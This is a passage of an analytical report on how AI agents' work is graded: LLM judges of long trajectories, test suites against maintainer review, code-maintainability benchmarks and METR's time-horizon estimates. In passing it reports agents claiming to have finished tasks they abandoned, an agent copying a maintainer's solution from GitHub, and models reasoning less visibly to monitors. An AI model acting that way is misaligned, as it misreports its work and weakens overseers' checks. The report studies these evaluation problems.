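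The judges relied mainly on text. Varying the number of final screenshots between one and sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. This helps explain the false passes, since an agent that stops early can still write that it has finished.

Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions led to a drop of only 1.8 points, so judges of this kind of work may do nearly as well if agents write down less of their reasoning. Agents do seem to be writing down less. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

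Asking several judges doesn't help much either. Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs. At least one judge in the pool was right on almost every run, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

### Accuracy against trace length

To grade a long trace, a judge must be able to find information in it. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using logs of a guessing game. A simulated player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon by querying a database, making guesses and learning which attributes of each guess match those of the hidden Pokémon. Models answer questions about the log, such as whether a name appeared in the database results of two particular rounds. The logs range from 32,000 to 4 million tokens (words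 or parts of words).

Most models got worse as the logs grew. Scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped sharply beyond 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 averaged below 30 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 up to 2 million tokens. These models date from 2025, and their tasks did not include grading.

The same study shows that total length can be a misleading measure of difficulty. At a fixed length of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 answered 68% of questions correctly when it had to go through about 540 tokens to gather the evidence, and 25% when it had to go through about 11,400. The questions also differed in other ways, so the spread of the evidence may not explain the whole gap. Still, a long trace whose decisive evidence is in one place may be easier to grade than a shorter one whose evidence is scattered.

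Measurements of judges' accuracy on long runs are hard to interpret because long runs differ from short ones in more than length. In OSReward, failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones. Sun and colleagues add that length itself makes verification harder, but the larger share of failures among long runs could make a judge look less accurate on them even if it read them just as well as short ones.

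Suppose a judge accepts 95% of sound runs and rejects 60% of faulty ones, whatever their length. If 60% of short runs and 20% of long runs are sound, its accuracy would be 81% on short runs and 67% on long ones, and the share of runs it wrongly passes would rise from 16% to 32%. The judge would still be just as good at telling sound work from faulty work, with a balanced accuracy of 77.5% at both lengths.

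In AgentRewardBench, judges' acceptance of sound work does fall steeply in long traces. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges, which accepted 84% to 88% of the sound runs in the shortest third of the traces but 18% to 48% in the longest third. These figures cover only sound runs, so the drop can't be explained by a larger share of failures among the long traces.

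Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they warn that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop. The longest third includes runs that hit the step limit. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, 707 of the benchmark's runs went over their step budget, and annotators had marked 94% of those as failures. The remaining successes, only about 40, are probably unusual, such as runs in which the agent completed the task but never stopped to say so. A judge might reject such a run because it seems unfinished.

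In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that judges of code were more likely to accept failed work when it came from more capable agents, even on the same tasks. More capable agents also take on longer tasks, so false passes could become more common as horizons grow, even if length itself had no effect on the judges.

Finding the step where a run went wrong gets harder as runs get longer. The method in *DeFA* (2026) identified the exact faulty step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. Part of that decline is unavoidable because a longer run has more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 5% of the time on a 20-step run and 1% of the time on a 100-step run.

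*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a stricter check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the recordings. It restarts each of 47 failed runs from many points, about 330 times per run, to find where the chance of success dropped. The judges named the decisive step in only 7 of their 188 answers. In 43 others they named a step that came after the task was already lost, and in 26 they found no mistake, although every run had failed.

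In other studies, seeing more of a run helps. *Let's Think in Two Steps*, for example, found that pass-or-fail verdicts tended to be more accurate on longer runs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, give a reason this can happen. They had models score individual actions in household tasks, first seeing the run only up to that action and then seeing all of it. In one task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. A model called JEV gave opening the microwave a score of 0.20 out of 1 for helping when it saw only the earlier steps, and 0.76 after it saw the whole run, in which the agent heated the mug and put it away.

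JEV's scores were also more useful for training when it saw whole runs. Liu and colleagues used the scores to help train a small model, which completed 82.9% of tasks when JEV had seen whole runs and 78.3% when JEV had seen only the steps up to each action. The question JEV answered made an even larger difference. When JEV saw whole runs but judged whether the task would succeed, instead of whether each action had helped, the trained model completed only 69.3%. The episodes had at most 30 actions, so nobody knows whether seeing whole runs still helps over several hundred.

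*trajectory-judge* also suggests that what a judge sees and is asked can matter more than length. The study planted single faults in runs of a simulated support desk. A judge shown only the request and the final reply seemed to detect between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the clean versions just as often because their text was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. Faults in this scripted setting are probably easier to see than a pentagon in a design task.

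### Judges that can inspect the result

The tools in AgentHorizon only let a judge search the recording. A judge might do better if it could open the finished spreadsheet or query the database. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the actions of each run in office and database tasks, so the judge could explore the state the agent left. For research tasks, the judge could search the web. The benchmark has 516 runs or search reports on 155 tasks.

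Tools raised the F1 scores of both models tested, from 59 to 72 for GPT-5-mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. F1 combines a judge's precision with the share of sound work it accepts. It can make a lenient judge look better than it is. If half the runs are sound, a judge that passes everything scores 67. Letting DeepSeek use its tools more often also helped, but asking the models to reason for longer did not help consistently.

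GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks and DeepSeek gained 25, but on tasks in the database system Postgres, the closest to the migration example, they gained only 2 and 6. Access to a database helps only if the judge runs the right query, and a judge that only counted the records would miss the swapped dates.

*OpenComputer* (2026) suggests that access to the real result matters more than access to more of the recording. On 120 runs, a judge that could retrieve extra screenshots agreed with human verdicts 95 times, while checks that read the application's state directly agreed 113 times. Such checks would also work after a run of any length, but someone has to write them in advance for each task, and they cover only what that person anticipated.

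I think these studies support using tools, but don't show that tools solve the problem of judging long recordings. Shi and colleagues left out tasks whose final state they couldn't reproduce and searches whose answers change quickly. Many real runs involve live websites or messages already sent, and replaying them would be impossible or harmful. The tools also don't help with delayed outcomes.

Judging with tools cost around 40 cents per recording in AgentHorizon, where GPT-5.5 used about half a million input tokens on each. That is cheap for a benchmark of a thousand runs, but a million verdicts for a training process would cost about $400,000.

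### How good are the reference verdicts?

All these error rates assume that the reference verdicts are right. One way to test this is to ask how often two people agree, but raw agreement can mislead. If two people each pass 90 of 100 runs without looking at them, they will agree on about 82 by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

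κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people agree on 90 runs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's labels with people's on 40 runs from HORIZON, their benchmark of agent failures. Kappa was 0.61 between people and 0.84 between people and the judge. This doesn't establish that the judge is more reliable than a person, because the labels described why a run had failed, for example through poor planning or a forgotten constraint. A run could have several causes, and people can disagree about them while agreeing that the run failed. The sample is also small, and by a rough calculation each kappa has a margin of error of between 0.1 and 0.2.

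People also disagree about plain verdicts. For OSReward, three annotators read each run and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. This work, including rechecking the hardest cases, took about 800 hours. Most of the 284 runs in the benchmark's hard subset had split the annotators. The best judge's balanced accuracy was about 70% on that subset, compared with 90% on the full set. Judges thus do worse where people are less sure, and some of their apparent errors may be errors in the human labels. The earlier recheck of 30 supposed successes in AgentRewardBench showed that false passes by experts can be common.

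AgentHorizon had similar trouble with runs that were meant to be successful. Its annotators made 850 recordings intended to satisfy their own instructions, but reviewers did not use 327 of them as examples of success because they couldn't resolve doubts about them. Reviewing took more than three hours per recording, and Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed. One of the remaining recordings has a reference verdict of success that looks debatable. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, marked the run as failed. Its stated reason was that a copy of some code was in the program's default folder instead of the one named in the instruction. If the judge read the recording correctly, some users would agree with it.

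The swapped recordings are more reliable evidence, because their correct verdicts follow from how the annotators built the pairs, and the reviewers kept all 850. The judges in the table still passed between 10% and 39% of the swapped recordings in the hard split.

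## Agent-written code judged by tests, by maintainers and by later months

The first grade for agent-written code usually comes from a test suite, within minutes. Later, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, may spend an hour deciding whether to merge the code into it. Over the following months, other people find out how hard the code is to change. Each later verdict can serve as the reference for judging an earlier one.

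Some gaps between test results and maintainers' judgments have nothing to do with time. A maintainer may reject a patch for a fault that a better test would have caught immediately, or because of a preference that another maintainer doesn't share. A delayed outcome is involved only when how much harm the fault does depends on what happens to the code later.

### Tests against a careful reading

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with manual review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. It passed those tests in 38% (±19 points) of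 its runs. METR then reviewed 15 submissions and found that none could be merged without changes.

Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. In one of the four, the central function was wrong, so the maintainers' tests had given a false pass on the behaviour they were meant to check.

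METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task. These estimates are rough because METR compared each submission with the human solution and didn't ask the maintainers.

One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji made of several characters. The agent's version has three input type checks that the human version lacks. It also adds one to a count and then checks whether the count is zero, which can never happen. A test that compares outputs can't detect that useless check, but a reader can.

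METR also discarded several runs in which the agent had found the maintainer's solution on GitHub. Even if the code in those runs was good, a pass would not accurately measure what the agent can do.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

Fifteen submissions from one model is a small sample, and METR's staff wouldn't have had to maintain the code. In March 2026, METR published a larger study with four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These are three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues that grades each patch by running the project's tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, covering 95 of the issues. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They reviewed as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the tests and METR asked them not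 to fault a patch for leaving out new tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' pass rates averaged 24.2 points below the tests', compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the tests passed about 58% of the agents' attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So roughly 11 points of the raw gap come from disagreements about quality that human patches also run into. The other 24 points come from patches that fell short of the projects' standards in ways the tests didn't cover. Delay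 accounts for none of the gap, because everything the maintainers objected to was already in the code when the agent stopped.

If the adjusted verdicts are right, about 42% of the patches that passed the tests were false passes, which METR describes as roughly half. False fails seem to have been rare. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one issue. If there were no false fails, the tests' balanced accuracy would be about 82%.

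The adjustment has weaknesses of its own. It assumes that maintainers never merge unsound work by mistake. If *s* is the share of sound patches and maintainers accept a share *f* of the unsound ones, the share they accept in total is

0.68*s* + *f*(1 − *s*).

With 34% accepted, *s* is 50% if *f* is zero but only 41% if *f* is 10%. The 68% baseline is also based on 47 patches, and a rough calculation puts its margin of error at 13 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, because these had been in their projects for years.

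As another check on whether fussy maintainers explained the result, METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores, so minor last-minute objections can't explain most of the gap.

Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor style or disregard for the project's conventions, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul argues that objections to code quality partly reflect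 the maintainer's taste. The differences between projects fit this view. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, whose strictness could account for much of the difference.

Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after the first review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. All five models are now more than a year old.

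### Does the gap grow with the task?

METR's only breakdown by task length uses estimates of how long each issue would take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by tests and about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers.

This whole difference could arise even if maintainers are stricter than the tests by the same amount at every task length. Suppose the pass rate by tests is 50% for 50-minute tasks and falls by 10 points each time task length doubles. If the maintainers' pass rate is 26 points lower at every length, it reaches 50% at about 8 minutes. METR concludes only that the tests overstate the level of performance, because the benchmark covers too narrow a range of task lengths to support a further conclusion.

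Comparing METR's two studies gives only weak evidence about whether tests are a poorer guide to mergeability on larger tasks. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average in the August study and 17 in the March study. None of the four test-passing submissions in August was mergeable, but if 40% of such submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about 13% of the time. METR also counted missing tests against the agent in August and told reviewers to ignore them in March.

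### Agents that must build on their own code

A maintainer who rejects code as hard to read is predicting that it will slow someone down later. One way to check such predictions is to assign a later change to the code and measure how long it takes.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. The agent starts with an empty folder and a description of what the program should do. At each later stage, it receives a new requirement and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text or a pattern. Later stages add support for JavaScript and C++, then searching by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python may pass the first tests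 but will have to rewrite much of the tool later.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure what happens to the code itself. *Structural erosion* is the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each "if" and each loop. Every function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code).

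Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines. The small functions have a combined mass of 200 and the large one has a mass of 120, so erosion is 120/320, or 37.5%. A second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

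Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in about three-quarters. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and raised its complexity from 13 to 92. The table gives results for four of the newest models tested, with human projects for comparison.

| Author of the code | Stages passing core tests | Stages passing all new tests | Stages passing all new and old tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
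|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 20.9% | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.0% | 18.9% | 10.7% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 40.3% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 473 human projects | – | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The three pass rates differ only in which tests count. Core tests cover behaviour that the description states or shows. The full set for a stage adds tests of hidden edge cases and error handling, which lowers GPT-5.5's pass rate from 66.8% to 28.1%. That drop comes from the wider tests, not from the passage of time. The further drop to 14.8% reflects accumulated mistakes, because a mistake made at the second stage fails its test again at every later stage.

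Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects' histories, though more slowly than in the agents' code. The comparison is rough, because the human projects range from hobby code to major frameworks with millions of lines, and the agents were adding whole features, which are bigger steps than many of the changes in the human projects' histories.

In this benchmark, erosion hardly predicted later trouble. Its correlation with the next stage's pass rate was −0.02, and its correlation with the next stage's cost was 0.17. Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, a large improvement by that measure, but the share of stages passing all tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

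Snorkel AI's public *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has no results for models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Snorkel AI lists newer models on a related benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design code libraries for other agents to use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 48.9%.

### Catching up with 233 days of development

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from human code, using 100 pairs of versions from real Python projects. The versions in each pair are separated on average by 233 days and 71 commits, or saved changes. The agents have to develop the older version until it passes the newer version's tests. An "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent changes the code to meet them. Then the tests run again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*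 (2026) uses a later release with 226 tasks.

The score takes every round into account. If the code after round *i* passes more tests than the starting version did, *aᵢ* is the fraction of the gap to the target that the agents have closed. If it passes fewer, *aᵢ* is negative and gives the fraction of originally passing tests lost. The overall score is the weighted average

Σ γⁱ*aᵢ* / Σ γⁱ,

where a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. A run that closes half the gap in the first round and then slips back to 30% scores 0.40 with γ = 1 and 0.37 with γ = 2.

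Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Most of them broke at least one previously working test in more than three-quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. Twelve of the 20 models broke tests more often in later rounds. This is weak evidence that damage accumulates, and Chen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the agents handled the easy requirements first and then resorted to trial and error on the hard ones.

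The results are weaker evidence about delay than the 233 days might suggest. The target is the same in every round, so the agents keep working on the same list of failing tests and never face a new requirement. A low score may only mean that the target was hard to reach.

SWE-CI also shows that a grader can reach opposite conclusions about maintainability depending on which proxy it uses. On the tasks that agents solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on a style checker, but all 20 scored worse on an index that accounts for complexity.

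### The same next task on two versions of the code

In both benchmarks, either the earlier code or a harder requirement could cause a later failure. To separate these causes, a benchmark would have to set the same next task on different versions of the earlier code.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, set this up with 1,377 issues from four existing benchmarks. For each issue, they emptied the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the original behaviour and didn't already resolve the issue. Then an agent tackled the issue twice, once starting from the human version and once from the agent's. The two starting points were equally good as measured by the tests for the original behaviour.

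In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents resolved fewer issues when they started from agent code than when they started from human code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in two of its four benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in one, which had only 16 issues. Each attempt ran once, so luck explains some of these differences. But in the 454 cases where only one starting point led to success, it was the human code 64% of the time, compared with about half if only luck were involved.

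The results weakly suggest that larger tasks leave more hidden problems in the code. Averaged over the four models, the drop was 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent's second patch has to change about two functions, and 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, where it has to change about eleven. But GPT-5 showed no drop on SWE-bench Pro, and the two benchmarks differ in more than the size of the changes.

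Standard measures of the first version's complexity and length didn't explain the failures. Changes to how the code checks its inputs or handles errors explained them better, multiplying the odds that only the human version would lead to success by 1.83. For example, an agent's code might return an empty value where the human code would stop with an error. The switched-off date rule in the database migration is a fault of this kind. But a judge linked the later failure to such a change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the failures remain unexplained.

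### New developers and months of use

Patel and colleagues used agents for the follow-up work. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application. Those who habitually used AI assistants and liked them worked with one, and the others worked without one. In the second phase, new developers each received one of these programs at random and extended it without AI.

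Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the new developers took or in the quality of their code. Any benefit from the earlier use of AI was small at most, and highly uncertain. The median AI user had finished the first phase in 31% less time, with no detectable harm to the next developer's work.

However, the experiment could have missed a small harm. Only about half the participants took part in the second phase, developers differ a lot in speed, and many of the times were self-reported because people had taken breaks. The experiment dates from late 2024, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat, before developers started handing whole tasks to agents.

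He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed real projects for months and found a less reassuring result. They looked for an optional settings file to identify 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had a similar recent history but never adopted it. They used the matched projects and the adopters' own earlier months to estimate how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. They treated the difference between that estimate and what actually happened as the effect of adoption.

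In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and complexity by just over 41%, and both stayed high. A further statistical model indicated that more warnings and greater complexity led projects to add less code afterwards. If that is right, a manager who evaluated Cursor after the first month would have judged it much more favourably than one who waited half a year.

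The evidence for cause and effect is weaker than in a randomised trial. The settings file shows that someone tried Cursor but not how much the team used it. Some of the matched projects probably used other AI tools, and a team that adopts a new editor may change other habits at the same time.

The two studies can both be right. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same feature to build, while projects with Cursor were free to build more, and more code can mean more to maintain even if each part is as good as before. The studies also differ in the number of later changes. If every change made the next one 2% slower, a trial with a single follow-up task would almost certainly miss the effect, but after 50 changes the work would take 2.7 times as long.

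The two studies also measured different things. Borg and colleagues timed people making a change, which is close to the result that matters. The study by He and colleagues mostly counted warnings and complexity, and complexity predicted later trouble poorly in both SlopCodeBench and the experiment by Patel and colleagues. The later fall in the amount of new code is more direct evidence of harm, though a project may also add less code because its main features are finished.

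Other researchers have looked at what happens to code after it joins a project. Patel and colleagues cite large analyses of GitHub projects, most from 2026, in which duplication and churn (the rewriting of recently written code) rose as AI assistants spread. Churn can be a sign of poor work, but programmers may also rewrite more because AI has made it easier. Counts of later defects or reverted changes would be closer to a reference verdict.

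### Faults that a grader could have found earlier

Many of the faults behind these gaps existed when the agent stopped work. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, the changed error handling was in the code from the start, and a test written for it would have failed immediately. The later task exposed the fault, but a wider set of tests could have caught it earlier.

To judge other faults, even a grader who reads every line needs a forecast of how the project will develop. Whether it was a mistake to tie the search tool in SlopCodeBench to Python depends on whether the tool later has to support a second language. If it never does, the Python-only version may be the better choice, because it is simpler and quicker to finish. Similarly, the complexity that built up in projects using Cursor does little harm if the owners abandon the project a month later.

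Maintainers may be good at such forecasts, since they know what users keep asking for. METR's study can't show whether they are, because its maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, and nobody later developed the patches they accepted or rejected.

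## METR's tests once tasks take longer than a working day

METR combines the verdicts on well over a thousand runs into one estimate of what an agent can do, called its time horizon. The estimate becomes very uncertain once agents can handle tasks that take a skilled person longer than a working day. This uncertainty would exist even if every verdict were right, so it is distinct from grading error. But the two are connected because METR can only use tasks it has some way to grade.

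### From verdicts to a horizon

Most of METR's tasks consist of written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it. Software engineers attempt each task under the same conditions as the agents. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times, so a task that takes one engineer two hours and another eight counts as four hours long.

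An agent then attempts each task several times. METR assumes that the agent's odds of success, meaning its chance of passing divided by its chance of failing, depend on task length as follows:

odds of success = (*h*/*t*)ᵝ.

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

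Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of two tasks. It passes a two-hour task six times and an 18-hour task twice, so its odds of success are 3 and 1/3. A curve with *h* = 6 hours and *β* = 1 fits both results exactly, since 6/2 = 3 and 6/18 = 1/3. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore six hours. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is an hour and a half. One more pass on the 18-hour task would raise the 50% horizon to about nine hours.

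METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results on its 228 tasks most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the fit gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6. The curve is shallow, with predicted success rates of 93% on ten-minute tasks, 66% on four-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks.

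### Few long tasks and fewer timed people

In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing four successful attempts at each of the other 26 would take more than 800 hours of skilled work, even if every task lasted only eight hours and nobody failed.

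In a note from March 2026, METR compared estimated task lengths with measured ones and concluded that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three. If METR's model of this noise is right, the average of four attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. The longest tasks therefore have some of the least certain lengths. They are also likely to be shorter than METR thinks, for the same reason that the best-scoring of 100 migrations tends to be worse than its noisy score.

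Running an agent eight times on one long task is much less informative than running it once on each of eight long tasks, because repeated runs usually have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. Under the usual fitted curve, independent runs would have done so in about 60% of cases.

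Because the suite has so few long tasks, the margins of error for strong models are very wide. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, since none took longer than 30 hours. Cotra also reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When an agent passes many of the longest tasks, the suite provides little evidence of how much further its horizon extends.

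Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR fits the trend only to models with 50% horizons of up to 16 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, follows the same rule.

### How much the analysis matters

METR's March note also tested how far different choices would change the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Change to the data or analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
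|---|---|
| No change | 12 hours |
| Count every run on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

Extra passes on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few unexpected failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed those failures to passes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. False fails on five-minute tasks could therefore make an agent look better at twelve-hour tasks.

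The correction for noise is very uncertain. METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. Adding about as much noise as the data probably already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning problems. Claude Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while its predecessor had never passed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR attributes the drop to the large effect a few tasks can have, and it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistical method.

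Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI models barely changed between two and 30 minutes. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves for the strongest models are nearly the same as METR's, so the correction has little effect on the longest horizons. But they warn that the pattern may not continue beyond the current tasks. If difficulty levelled off again between, say, two days and two weeks, a small improvement in ability could produce a huge jump in the measured horizon.

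In a more recent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human task times, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

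The trend is more stable because an error that changes all the human times by the same factor cancels out. If every time were double its true value, an improvement from three hours to six would really be one from 1.5 hours to three, which is still one doubling. An error that grew with task length would not cancel. For example, stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, their quick times would make those tasks look too short, and progress would be faster than METR's plot suggests.

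The doubling time is more sensitive to which tasks METR includes. For models released since 2023, the January revision of the suite shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131, a larger change than any in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

This uncertainty about human times doesn't make any pass/fail grade wrong. If METR discovered that a ten-hour task takes a person 20 hours, the horizon would change, but every pass on that task would still be correct.

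### The November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

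A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, three weeks shorter than the January figure. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress has sped up, because the January revision showed that new tasks alone can shift the doubling time by more than three weeks.

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that require judgment and provide no quick feedback. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

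Scoring arguments is a form of grading, so that result suggests that models are still weaker graders than people on at least some work that no program can check. The result for the evaluation designs is harder to interpret. The models fell short of what METR's staff wanted, but a count of zero doesn't show by how much. The staff also judged the designs by their own needs, and another organisation might have found some of them useful.

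### Real requests at OpenAI

Unlike most requests that people make at work, METR's tasks come with a scoring method. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its models could complete, without help, 46% of its own researchers' requests that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

These rates are low compared with METR's. METR's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, predicts success on about 70% of three-hour tasks and 60% of six-hour tasks. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two figures, with a typical length of 2.8 hours for the shorter requests and 5.7 for the longer ones, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and a *β* of about 0.66. Two points are very little to fit a curve to, but they suggest that success on real requests starts much lower than on METR's tasks and falls about as quickly with length.

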